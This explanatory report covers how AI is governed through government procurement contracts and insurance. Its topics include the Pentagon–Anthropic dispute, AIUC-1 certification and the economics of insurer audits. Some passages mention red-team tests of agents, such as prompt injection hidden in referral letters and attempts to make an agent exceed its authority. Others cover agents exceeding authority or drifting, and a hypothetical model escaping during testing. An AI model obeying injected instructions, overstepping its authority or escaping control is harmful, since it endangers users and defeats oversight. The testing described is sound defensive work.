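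The attached clause requires the contractor to test for bias, document known failures and confirm every year that the system still complies. On request, the contractor must describe any adversarial tests it ran before deployment, but the clause doesn't require it to run any. The contractor must also give advance notice of changes to safety policies that are likely to affect the department's use.

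If the contractor breaks these terms, the department can set a deadline to fix the breach. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure for other officials awarding future contracts, or end the contract. The duties to disclose are material too, so a contractor that concealed a known danger could lose payment even if the danger was unrelated to politics.

Of the three American texts, the Energy Department's does the most to help a buyer learn about an AI system, judge it and act on the findings. But it excludes national security systems and, for now, the management and operating contracts under which companies and universities run the department's national laboratories, where much of its most advanced AI work happens.

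No penalty under the Energy clause, M-26-04 or the GSA clause appears to be public. The Energy clause is seven months old and the GSA clause has been mandatory for less than two months, so the lack of public penalties is weak evidence of either good compliance or lax enforcement.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government used its buying power most forcefully in 2026, against Anthropic, which had rejected a contract term. The Pentagon had hired the company in July 2025 under a two-year prototype agreement. Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, where the military also used its model, Claude, through Palantir's software. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets for the campaign in Iran.

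A January 2026 strategy memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI service contracts. Suppliers would have to drop any restriction that went beyond the law. The memo also directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work. Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms, so a model that refused a lawful order would be unacceptable even if the contract allowed every lawful use.

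Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The company said its Pentagon contracts had never included either use. It accepted a wide range of other military work.

On 27 February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. President Trump then directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hours after the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, negotiated in a few days. Sam Altman later admitted the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

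OpenAI's agreement allowed "any lawful use" and addressed surveillance and autonomous weapons by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. On 2 March Altman announced amendments under which OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. The amendments would also require a separate agreement for the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, to use the system.

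Tillipman finds two weaknesses in this wording. Because it refers to applicable laws, the ban may cover only what the law already forbids, and the government initially decides what that is. The word "intentionally" narrows the ban further. Analysts might ask a model to trace a foreign smuggling ring through purchased phone records, and the result might include the daily movements of 3,000 Americans. The government could argue that it never intended to watch those people, and the contract language OpenAI has disclosed doesn't define surveillance.

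OpenAI says its main protection is technical. The Pentagon reaches the model only through the cloud, and OpenAI runs the filters and monitoring software, with security-cleared staff involved. These controls could stop a forbidden use as it happens, which a contract alone can't do. But the published terms don't specify what happens if a filter blocks something lawful. Altman told employees that they don't get to make operational decisions, and that he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted.

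Anthropic sued in a federal court in California over the president's directive and a designation under defence procurement law. It challenged a second designation, under a separate supply chain statute, in the federal appeals court in Washington. In March the California judge temporarily blocked the directive and the first designation. In April the Washington court declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. Neither interim ruling settled whether the designations were lawful.

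Anthropic's discount agreement with GSA outlasted the president's directive. In September, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) listed Anthropic among the companies whose agreements were due to expire at the end of that month. The agreement doesn't show how much agencies were still using Claude.

### Who should decide what the military may do with AI

The Pentagon's case begins with democratic accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws that govern the armed forces, and courts can rule on whether officials have broken them, but nobody elects the directors of an AI company. An aircraft maker doesn't choose which missions its planes fly. If an AI supplier's terms of service forbid a kind of weapon or intelligence work that the law permits, the supplier puts its own judgement in place of the public's.

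The Pentagon also has a practical argument against letting suppliers enforce their own limits, which is that a supplier with that power may be able to disable a tool in the middle of an operation. Suppose a unit uses a model to sort reports of incoming drones, and the supplier's filter misclassifies the work as autonomous targeting. The unit could lose its warnings within seconds, before it could appeal. A faulty update from the supplier could have the same effect. If the military used four suppliers with different limits, commanders would also have to remember which model might refuse which order. Tillipman writes that OpenAI's arrangement appealed to the government because it removed the risk of a supplier disabling a tool mid-operation.

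Hegseth's memo states that adopting AI too slowly is more dangerous than using imperfectly aligned systems. If a rival power fields better AI first, soldiers may die because their own side spent a year negotiating restrictions.

Part of Anthropic's case was that its models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets on their own. A developer knows more than its customers about how its product fails. A company that makes car brakes would be right to refuse to sell them for aircraft if it knew they would fail on landing.

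The company argued that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. Officials can lawfully buy many kinds of personal data, but the labour of combining them used to limit what anyone could learn. A model can assemble scattered records into detailed accounts of millions of people's lives. A contract allowing "any lawful use" would therefore permit surveillance that legislators never considered. The people affected may never find out, so they can't easily challenge it in court.

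Anthropic could also argue that it was not stopping the government from doing anything, because the Pentagon could buy another model, build its own or ask Congress to require suppliers to comply. Companies routinely sell software with restrictions on its use, and officials can read them before signing a contract.

The two sides' best arguments only partly answer each other. The danger of losing a tool mid-operation is a strong objection to letting the supplier shut it off remotely, but a weaker objection to a limit both sides agree on in advance, because commanders can plan around a function they know they don't have. Anthropic's doubts about reliability are strongest for today's models and would be weaker if independent tests showed that a later system made fewer fatal mistakes than soldiers do.

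Accountability is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but it doesn't by itself justify the designation. The defence procurement law concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system. To apply it, the government must also argue that Anthropic's control over its own model created a comparable danger. The military reportedly kept using Claude in Iran, which makes that harder to believe, though the Pentagon could answer that it had no replacement ready.

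The dispute was almost entirely about who decides whether a use is acceptable. None of the disclosed terms would have helped the Pentagon learn how often a model proposes the wrong target, or given anyone outside the military a way to check. Anthropic's limits would have restricted how the Pentagon used the system, which may be valuable when the buyer is a military, but would not have helped it understand the system.

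### Why contracts can't replace public law

Tillipman argues that the rules for military AI increasingly come from deals between the government and individual companies, and that such deals can't substitute for legislation. Unlike a statute, which is debated publicly and binds everyone it covers, a contract binds only its parties, who can change it whenever they agree. OpenAI's surveillance terms changed within days because of a public backlash, and most of what the public knows about them comes from the company's announcements.

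Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that thinks the government has broken the terms usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. A ruling may take months or years, which is too late to prevent the surveillance or strike in dispute. Many of the Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly "other transactions", flexible agreements outside the main federal purchasing rules. The usual law on contract disputes doesn't apply to them, so the supplier has only the protections it negotiated.

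If the military uses a model through another company's product, the developer may have no direct contract with the government for that use. The developer's limits on that use then depend on its agreement with the other company.

A supplier can threaten to leave, but leaving doesn't undo a forbidden use, and the government may not let the supplier go. According to the Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, military commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration was prepared to use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was available.

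Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts should settle questions such as domestic surveillance and lethal targeting, because the people most affected take no part in contract negotiations and the government is both a party to the deal and the first interpreter of the law. She doesn't claim that contracts are useless. A fair objection is that Congress had not passed a law on these questions, so the alternative to contract terms was often no specific rule. Statutes can also fail, especially if officials interpret them in secret.

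These problems are much smaller for the hospital because it can't rewrite the law or force its supplier to keep working, and both sides want the agent to record allergies correctly. A contract is far better suited to settling how an agent records allergies than to setting the limits of state power.

### California's order and Europe's model clauses

In March 2026, California responded to the Anthropic dispute with Governor Newsom's executive order N-5-26, which told state officials to develop certifications for companies that want to sell AI to the state. Vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The order also provides for the state to review federal supply chain designations itself, so a company that the federal government has excluded may still be able to sell to California.

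California asks suppliers to show that they have limits on misuse, whereas the Pentagon, in Hegseth's memo, asked for such limits to be removed. But a vendor's description of its own safeguards is weak evidence that they work. These descriptions would be more useful if the state had someone test a sample of them.

The European Union's model contract clauses for AI come closer to the hospital's contract. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the first set in 2023 and revised it in 2025 to fit the AI Act. The fuller version is for systems the Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version is for the rest. Both cover only matters specific to AI, so the buyer attaches the clauses to a contract that covers price and liability.

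Under the fuller version, the supplier must identify and reduce risks before delivery, including through testing. It must also provide technical documentation, make sure the system keeps logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The buyer and supplier can write the required accuracy into the contract, and the buyer can have the supplier audited. The hospital could use these terms to demand error rates, set a limit of one missed allergy in 10,000 letters, and check whether the system meets it.

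The European clauses also answer part of Tillipman's objection, because elected legislators debated most of the underlying requirements in public when they wrote the AI Act. The contract applies those requirements to a particular purchase. But the Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so the clauses offer no model for the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. They are also voluntary, so a town council in a hurry can still sign the supplier's standard terms, with no right to an audit.

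## How an insurer can turn audit results into a price

A town council that signs an AI supplier's standard terms may have no right to an audit. The council's insurer can still ask for one, because it needs to know how likely a loss is before it sets a price. It can then charge less if the result is good. How much the discount rewards safety depends on the quality of the audit.

### What goes into a premium

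An insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. If a hospital's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $5 million of damage, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. The insurer adds its costs, such as staff, brokers' commissions and claims handling. It also adds a margin in case it has misjudged the risk or several customers have losses in the same year. With $30,000 for costs and a $20,000 margin, the hospital would pay $150,000.

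For AI, the margin could easily be larger. If the insurer thinks the chance of a loss is anywhere from 1% to 8%, the expected loss ranges from $50,000 to $400,000, and a cautious insurer will charge near the top of that range. An audit that ruled out the worst cases would lower the premium even if the insurer's best guess stayed at 2%.

Once the hospital is insured, it has less reason to pay a clerk to check the agent's work, because the insurer will pay for most of the damage. This weaker incentive to take care is called moral hazard. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, its size depends mainly on the policy limit, the most that the insurer will pay. The article's author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them. The company did not fund the research.

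Trout lists several ways for insurers to restore the incentive. They can set a deductible (the part of each loss that the customer pays), charge each customer according to its risk, or monitor what customers do. They can also require particular safeguards and refuse to pay a claim if the customer broke the policy's terms.

Insurers also face adverse selection, much as buyers of AI do. If every hospital pays the same premium, careful hospitals pay for the mistakes of careless ones. Some careful hospitals will decide the insurance isn't worth the price and drop it. The remaining customers are riskier on average, so the insurer has to raise the premium, which drives out more of the careful ones.

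### A worked example

The following figures are invented. An insurer covers 200 companies that use AI agents. Half are careful and have a 1% chance each year of a $10 million loss, while the other half are careless and have a 5% chance. The expected loss is $100,000 a year for a careful company and $500,000 for a careless one. Without an audit the insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges each company $300,000 a year before adding its costs and margin. A careless company that became careful would cut its expected loss by $400,000 a year but save nothing on its premium.

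Now suppose the insurer requires a strong audit, which passes 95% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones. The 115 companies that pass, 95 careful and 20 careless, have combined expected losses of $19.5 million, or about $170,000 each. The 85 that fail, only five of them careful, have expected losses averaging about $476,000 each. A weak audit also passes 95% of careful companies, but 80% of careless ones.

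| | No audit | Weak audit | Strong audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium after a pass | $300,000 | $283,000 | $170,000 |
| Premium after a fail | $300,000 | $420,000 | $476,000 |
| Average premium for a careless company | $300,000 | $310,000 | $415,000 |
| Average premium for a careful company | $300,000 | $290,000 | $185,000 |
| What a careless company saves by becoming careful | $0 | $21,000 | $230,000 |

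The saving in the last row is the improvement in a company's chance of passing multiplied by the difference between the two prices. Under the strong audit, becoming careful raises the chance of passing by 75 percentage points, and passing lowers the price by about $307,000. Under the weak audit, becoming careful raises the chance by only 15 points, and passing lowers the price by $137,000. A worse audit therefore weakens the incentive to be careful, both because care has less effect on the result and because the insurer adjusts the price less in response.

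The strong audit passes on to the company about 58% of the $400,000 benefit of taking care, and the weak one about 5%. Suppose a careless company could become careful by spending $150,000 a year on testing and supervision. This would be well worth doing because it would prevent $400,000 of expected losses. The company would do it under the strong audit, which would save it $230,000, but not under the weak one, which would save it only $21,000.

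Audit quality also determines whether careful companies buy insurance. Suppose each company will pay up to twice its own expected loss for cover. A careful company would then refuse to pay $300,000, or even the $283,000 the insurer would charge after it passed the weak audit. If careful companies left, the insurer would have to charge the careless ones $500,000. Careful companies that passed the strong audit would stay, because the insurer would charge them $170,000.

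A deductible can help where the audit is weak. If each company had to pay the first $1 million of a loss, a careless one would expect to pay $50,000 a year and a careful one $10,000. Becoming careful would therefore save a company $40,000 a year, nearly twice the incentive that the weak audit provides. A coverage limit has a similar effect. If the policy paid at most $6 million of a $10 million loss, becoming careful would save the company $160,000 a year on the uninsured $4 million. Neither method requires the insurer to know who is careful, but both leave customers with less protection, and a small company might not survive a $4 million bill.

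A careful company saves $115,000 on average when the insurer introduces the strong audit, before paying for the audit itself. Even at the lowest AI Assurance Level, an audit of a frontier developer costs more than twice that, so a deployer could not justify buying one for this saving alone. It would need a cheaper audit, or one that its supplier had already bought and could share with every customer.

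### What could break the example

The insurer in the example knows that careful companies have a 1% chance of a loss each year and careless ones 5%. Real insurers don't have such figures for AI agents and would need a long time to collect them. An insurer with 20 careless customers would see no losses in more than a third of years, and might conclude that they were safe. By the time it had enough data to be confident, its customers would be using different models.

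Common definitions would at least let insurers pool what they learn. In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. The response proposes a shared way of classifying AI incidents and near misses. Reports would record what failed, what harm followed, how long the failure took to detect and which safeguard limited the damage.

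The example also assumes that losses are independent. With 100 careful customers, an insurer would expect one loss a year, and it would see five or more in a year about once every 300 years. But suppose all 100 use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that hits everyone at once. The expected loss per customer is still $100,000, so the insurer would still collect $10 million a year before costs, but in a year when the fault occurred it would owe $1 billion. Auditing each company separately might not reveal this danger, because each could be using the model carefully.

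A company that fails its audit may also try to hide the result. If it can buy cover for $300,000 from an insurer that doesn't ask about audits, it won't pay $476,000 to one that does. The insurer that doesn't ask would lose about $176,000 a year on each such customer and would eventually have to raise its price or start asking, but until then the audit would have much less effect.

Finally, the calculation assumes that one company improves while the others stay the same. If 98% of companies were already careful, the insurer would know that most failed audits were the auditor's mistakes. It would charge about $198,000 after a fail and $102,000 after a pass, so a remaining careless company would save only about $73,000 by improving. Prices could therefore help make a careless industry more careful but do less to change the last few careless companies. The insurer might do better to refuse to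 cover those companies or to require specific safeguards.

### AIUC-1, from test to policy

AIUC has made the most developed attempt to link audits with AI insurance. It launched publicly in July 2025 with a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared the idea to cheaper car insurance for drivers whose cars have airbags.

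The standard has 51 requirements covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society, according to *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026). AIUC gives the example of an agent that tries to issue a refund without authority. The developer would have to show which tools the agent can use, what limits apply to its transactions and what records it keeps. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority.

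Many of AIUC-1's requirements are less demanding than the word "standard" suggests. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kvist said that much of the standard concerns disclosure, so that a hospital and a shop can each decide which risks to accept. A hospital should read the whole audit report, because a certified agent can still have a weakness that matters more in medicine than in retail.

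Certification typically takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop the standard. AIUC first compares the agent's safeguards with the requirements and works with the developer to close the gaps. An outside auditor then checks the developer's policies and controls. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says this includes reviewing the live product's code, settings and logs. AIUC runs the adversarial tests itself, reviews all the evidence and issues the certificate.

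Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and the British standards body BSI also audits operational controls. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. Quarterly tests are better than an annual inspection, but an agent could still run for almost three months after a risky update before anyone retested it.

Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that first-round tests sometimes find failure rates of up to 25% for certain attacks, and that new safeguards often cut those rates by 90%. With a cut that size, an agent that had failed 250 of 1,000 attacks would fail about 25, which would make the product safer even if no insurer changed its price. The interviewer, who had invested in AIUC, objected, citing research in which human attackers got past every defence they faced. Kvist replied that AIUC adds new attacks each quarter and that deciding when to stop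 testing is a judgement about cost. The second-round figure is therefore best read as a measure of resistance to the attacks AIUC tried.

Stan's article describes AIUC as underwriting the risk, but its founders say established insurers carry the risk and pay the claims. AIUC planned to become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on insurers' behalf. Its pay would depend partly on the insurers' profit from those policies, so large losses would leave it with little or nothing.

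The first policy went to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) dates the policy to February and lists data leaks and financial losses from false answers among the risks covered. ElevenLabs reports that its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. In August Lovable, whose product lets people build software by describing it, became the first coding platform to earn the certificate. Its customers have cover through Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share risks. LRQA, an assurance company that is recruiting pilot clients for AIUC-1, names UiPath and Intercom as other early adopters of the standard, but adopters don't necessarily buy a policy.

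ElevenLabs also offers its customers a quicker route to certification. It says that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way there, and that one customer finished in four weeks. This spreads the cost of testing across many companies, as a shared supplier audit would. But it also means that many certified agents will rely on the same safeguards, so a single flaw could cause losses for all of those customers at the same time.

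### Whether the results move prices

At its launch, AIUC said the cost and availability of insurance "are tied directly to audit results" (Insurance Journal, *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed*, 2025). Co-founder Rajiv Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that red-team tests show how often an agent fails and in what way. Insurers already know roughly what a data leak or a lawsuit costs, so they can combine those costs with the test results in a pricing model. A policy could also pay a fixed sum whenever an agent does something specified in advance, which would avoid a long argument over the size of the loss.

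This method is weakest when it converts test failures into real losses. Suppose hidden instructions in referral letters fool a hospital's agent 6% of the time. If ten patients a year try this, the hospital can expect it to work about once every 20 months, but if 10,000 try it, it can be expected to work 600 times a year. The test measures how well the agent resists an attack but doesn't measure how many people will attack it. Tests are more useful for comparing two agents that do the same job, because both are likely to face a similar number of attackers.

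There appears to be no public evidence that AIUC-1 results change premiums, such as a published case in which a better test result lowered one. ElevenLabs did not announce its premium, policy limit or insurer. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports a claim that AIUC's policies cover losses of up to $50 million, but the company did not name the insurers behind them. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that AIUC has since raised another $40 million and argues that with this kind of cover "the premium becomes the audit", which may turn out to be right.

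The published record shows that passing the audit can give a developer access to insurance. That gives developers a reason to pass, because an enterprise customer may refuse to buy an uninsured agent. But a developer just above the pass mark gets the same access as one far above it, so only a difference in price or terms would reward further improvement.

### One company writes the standard and sells the cover

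AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to the credit rating agencies that borrowers paid before the 2008 crash.

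This criticism has some merit. The developer pays AIUC for certification, which gives AIUC the usual incentive to be lenient. AIUC also helps clients fix the weaknesses it finds, so it later judges work it advised on. Zeltser adds that developers choose their own auditor and, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", decide which agent to submit. By contrast, separate bodies accredit the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, and the accounting profession governs SOC 2.

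AIUC's founders reply that insurance removes the temptation to be lenient. Rating agencies got their fees whether or not the bonds they rated failed, but if the agents AIUC certified caused large losses, it would earn less and its insurers might stop working with it. The founders point to Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation that insurers funded after electric wiring began causing house fires. But those insurers also paid the claims, whereas AI developers pay AIUC to test their own agents.

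The reply works only if AIUC stands to lose more from a bad certificate than it gains by issuing one. The founders put certification fees at roughly five to six figures a year. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AIUC would lose an $80,000 fee by failing a careless developer. If it passes the developer, the insurer charges $170,000 for a policy with an expected loss of $500,000, and so loses $330,000 on average. If AIUC's pay falls by 10% of that loss, a wrong pass costs it $33,000, which is less than the fee, so it is still better off being lenient. If its share is 30%, a wrong pass costs it $99,000, and it does better by failing the developer. AIUC hasn't published its share.

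Timing also matters, because fees arrive every year but a serious loss may not happen for a decade. Dattani expects almost every valuable AI product to need outside testing but only some to need insurance, so some certified developers may never buy a policy. AIUC earns a fee from those developers and loses no insurance income if their agents fail, which puts it much closer to the position of a rating agency.

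In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence". It also advises banks that a supplier's certificate doesn't prove the agent is set up properly in their own systems. Zeltser recommends treating an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence and asking which agent, model version and data it covered, and what the latest quarterly tests found. The strongest support for AIUC's position would be an unconnected insurer that earned nothing from certification and charged less to cover certified agents.

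### Rival products in late 2026

Other insurers and start-ups are entering the market, partly because standard policies increasingly exclude AI. These companies differ in what they cover and in the evidence they use to judge a customer.

Testudo, which arranges policies on behalf of Lloyd's insurers, covers legal costs and damages when somebody sues over an AI system's output. FinTech Global's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m* reports that the insurers Apollo, Atrium and QBE back it. According to Atrium, Testudo draws on its own litigation data and offers tools that score a customer's AI risk. Lawsuit records, unlike red-team tests, show which uses of AI lead to expensive claims. But the records alone wouldn't help an insurer tell a careful hospital from a careless one using the same agent, so the insurer would need accurate risk scores to do that.

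Armilla offers higher limits. Its policy covers generative AI and autonomous agents for up to $25 million per organisation, according to FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M* (March 2026).

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, announced $10 million in funding in October, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). It plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block harmful actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Constant monitoring would avoid the three-month gap between AIUC's tests and show how an agent behaves with real customers. Having its own money at risk would also give Harbor a direct reason to block carefully. But if all its customers relied on the same monitoring software, one fault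 could expose them all at once.

Existing cyber insurers are changing their policies too, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026). Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized businesses, went further and announced a separate AI policy in November. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) presents it as filling gaps in ordinary cyber and general liability cover. Sales begin on 1 January 2027.

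Cowbell's policy pays out after an "AI Incident", according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Such incidents include an agent exceeding its authority, exposing data, giving unsafe answers or drifting from its normal behaviour. The policy can cover the customer's own losses as well as claims by other people. If an agent at a small clinic sent 2,000 patients the wrong instructions, the policy might pay to investigate the fault, correct the instructions and defend a lawsuit. It can also cover money an agent pays out by mistake and usage charges that build up when an agent gets stuck in a loop.

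This describes much more of what can go wrong than most cyber policies do, but Cowbell's announcement doesn't mention audits or explain how Cowbell will set prices. If two clinics pay the same premium and only one tests its agent, the policy will protect both without rewarding the more careful one. Before buying, a clinic can find out whether better safeguards would lower its premium by asking for two quotes, one based on its current safeguards and one on those it would have after fixing the faults found in a test.

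## Whether insurance makes AI safer

Offering a clinic a lower quote for better safeguards gives it a reason to improve, but that doesn't mean insured clinics harm fewer patients than uninsured ones. An uninsured clinic already has a reason to be careful, because patients can sue it. Insurance weakens that reason by paying most of the damages, an effect called moral hazard. Insurance makes patients safer only if the insurer's discounts, inspections and conditions prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

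The net regulatory effect of insurance is the harm the insurer prevents minus the harm added by moral hazard. Suppose a clinic's AI agent causes an average of $100,000 of harm a year when the clinic faces lawsuits without insurance. Once insured, the clinic checks the agent less, which would raise the harm to $130,000 if the insurer did nothing. If the insurer's demands prevent $50,000 of that harm, $80,000 remains and the net regulatory effect is $20,000. If they prevent only $20,000, $110,000 remains, and patients would have been safer if the clinic had stayed uninsured.

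The comparison assumes that patients can sue. The Institute for Law & AI published comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) in which legal researchers warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. A company that doesn't have to compensate the people it harms has little reason to insure against harming them.

### Where liability alone falls short

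In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout argues that insurers can improve on liability only where companies are less careful than the law intends. Trout works at AIUC, so he has an interest in the answer, but his conclusions don't simply favour the company's current business. He thinks customers already punish suppliers for everyday product failures, so insurance can add less there. He sees more potential for insurance in rare disasters that hurt outsiders, such as a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes.

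One weakness of liability is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the owners expect to lose only $500,000. A safeguard costing $2 million a year would halve the risk and prevent $5 million of expected harm, yet it would save the owners only $250,000. If the start-up were fully insured at a price that tracked its risk, the safeguard would cut its premium by $5 million, more than the safeguard costs. But the owners won't choose to pay at least $10 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $500,000, so they would insure only if the law required it.

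Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay for the harm it causes. Trout used to think this was the main problem in frontier AI, and was surprised to conclude that it wasn't. He estimates that a single company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay a claim of that size themselves. Smaller start-ups probably could not, and in 2025 he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies' revenue has grown enormously since then, but much of it is already committed to computing and staff.

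Trout puts more weight on competition. Safety research costs a lot at the start, and rivals can often copy the results, so a developer that spends a year studying a rare danger may fall behind while its competitors benefit. An insurer that covers all of them gains whenever any of them avoids a disaster, regardless of which one is ahead. Developers also share a reputation, so one careless company could turn the public against the whole industry.

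Founders of technology companies tend to be optimistic, and people often treat a very small risk as zero. Insurers make mistakes too, but regulators force them to think about rare losses. European rules, for example, require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

Finally, a developer may expect the government to rescue it or look after its victims. Insurance moves some of that cost back to the industry, up to the policy's limit. This may be the least important of Trout's points, because a developer that expects a disaster to bring harsh new laws has less reason to count on a rescue.

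Insurance can correct these problems only if insurers make the effort. Trout finds that they do more for a few large customers than for thousands of small ones, and people in the industry told him that policies above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and so do mutuals, which their policyholders own. Clear and strict liability also helps, because it makes preventing an accident a better investment than hiring lawyers to argue about fault.

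### Private regulators or damage control

Legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the optimistic case for insurance in a 2012 article, which they condensed in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*. They argue that insurers often know more than officials about which precautions work, and that competition pushes them to use this knowledge. An official usually has to decide whether every warehouse needs sprinklers. An insurer can charge each owner for the extra risk of not having them, which gives someone storing paper more reason to install them than someone storing bricks.

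Insurers can also encourage precautions that help other people. Thieves can't tell which cars contain a hidden tracking device, so each device also protects cars that don't have one. An individual owner gets no reward for protecting other cars, but an insurer with many customers does. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that discounts for one such device often reached 20%. Insurers also paid for crash tests and wrote many of the standards behind modern fire codes. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* identifies seven kinds of regulatory activity by insurers, including designing contracts, funding research and working with public regulators.

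In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued that most of insurers' efforts to reduce harm only limit a problem that insurance created, as when an insurer brings a clinic's annual harm down from $130,000 to $110,000 after insurance had raised it. They also doubt that insurers have much reason to go further. If one insurer pays to make a factory safer, a rival can win the factory's business the next year with a lower premium and benefit from the improvement.

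Schwarcz then applied the argument to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), written with Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may learn to price the risk of crashes by self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and fairly common. They expect much less for general-purpose models and agents. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim's insurer may never discover that AI was involved. Even when the insurer does find out, nobody has good evidence about which safeguards would have helped.

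Schwarcz and Wolff's companion essay, *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), predicts that insurers will set premiums by a company's revenue and sector, as they mostly do for cyber insurance. Two banks of the same size would then pay the same, even if only one had tested its AI agents. Insurers could stay profitable this way even though safety work wouldn't lower their customers' premiums.

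AIUC is trying to do better than this with technical tests, but Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism will stand until there is public evidence that insurers charge lower premiums for better test results.

### Cyber insurance before and after ransomware

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would discover which defences worked, offer discounts for them and update their advice every year, much faster than a regulator could.

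Cyber insurance was profitable for several years. In 2017 two attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion of insured losses, but cyber insurers still paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year, according to Trout's article. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, then surged. By 2020 claims had risen to around two-thirds of premiums, and insurers doubled or tripled the price for many customers.

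Trout attributes the jump to the pandemic, which few people foresaw, and notes that the ratio has since come back down. He concludes that insurers price cyber risk fairly well overall. But this ratio shows only whether premiums cover claims. An insurer that collects $100 million and pays out $32 million can profit whether its customers are careful or careless. Trout acknowledges that the totals are weak evidence of how well insurers price individual customers. Those individual prices matter because a lower premium would reward a company for improving its defences.

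Insurers did ask more of their customers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits their nervousness about cyber risk with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity when logging in) a standard precaution. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that insurers mostly check for safeguards by questionnaire. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers also struggle to learn from their own claims, because the lawyers who oversee an investigation may not want a record of which safeguards were missing. Insurers probably helped spread multi-factor authentication, but it's unclear how many attacks this prevented.

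Insurers may also have made matters worse for people who weren't their customers. Avraham and Porat (2023) point out in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that when insurers pay ransoms, they help criminals fund further attacks, which increase demand for insurance. A comparison of insured and uninsured companies would miss this harm, because the extra attacks could hit either group.

### Nuclear plants, fuel tanks and operating theatres

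The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the best-known attempt to insure a technology that could cause a catastrophe. At first, private insurers provided $60 million of liability cover per nuclear plant and the government promised another $500 million. The industry later took over the government's share. By 2024, each site had to carry $500 million of private cover. If damages from an accident exceeded that, every US operator would owe up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, bringing the total cover to roughly $16 billion.

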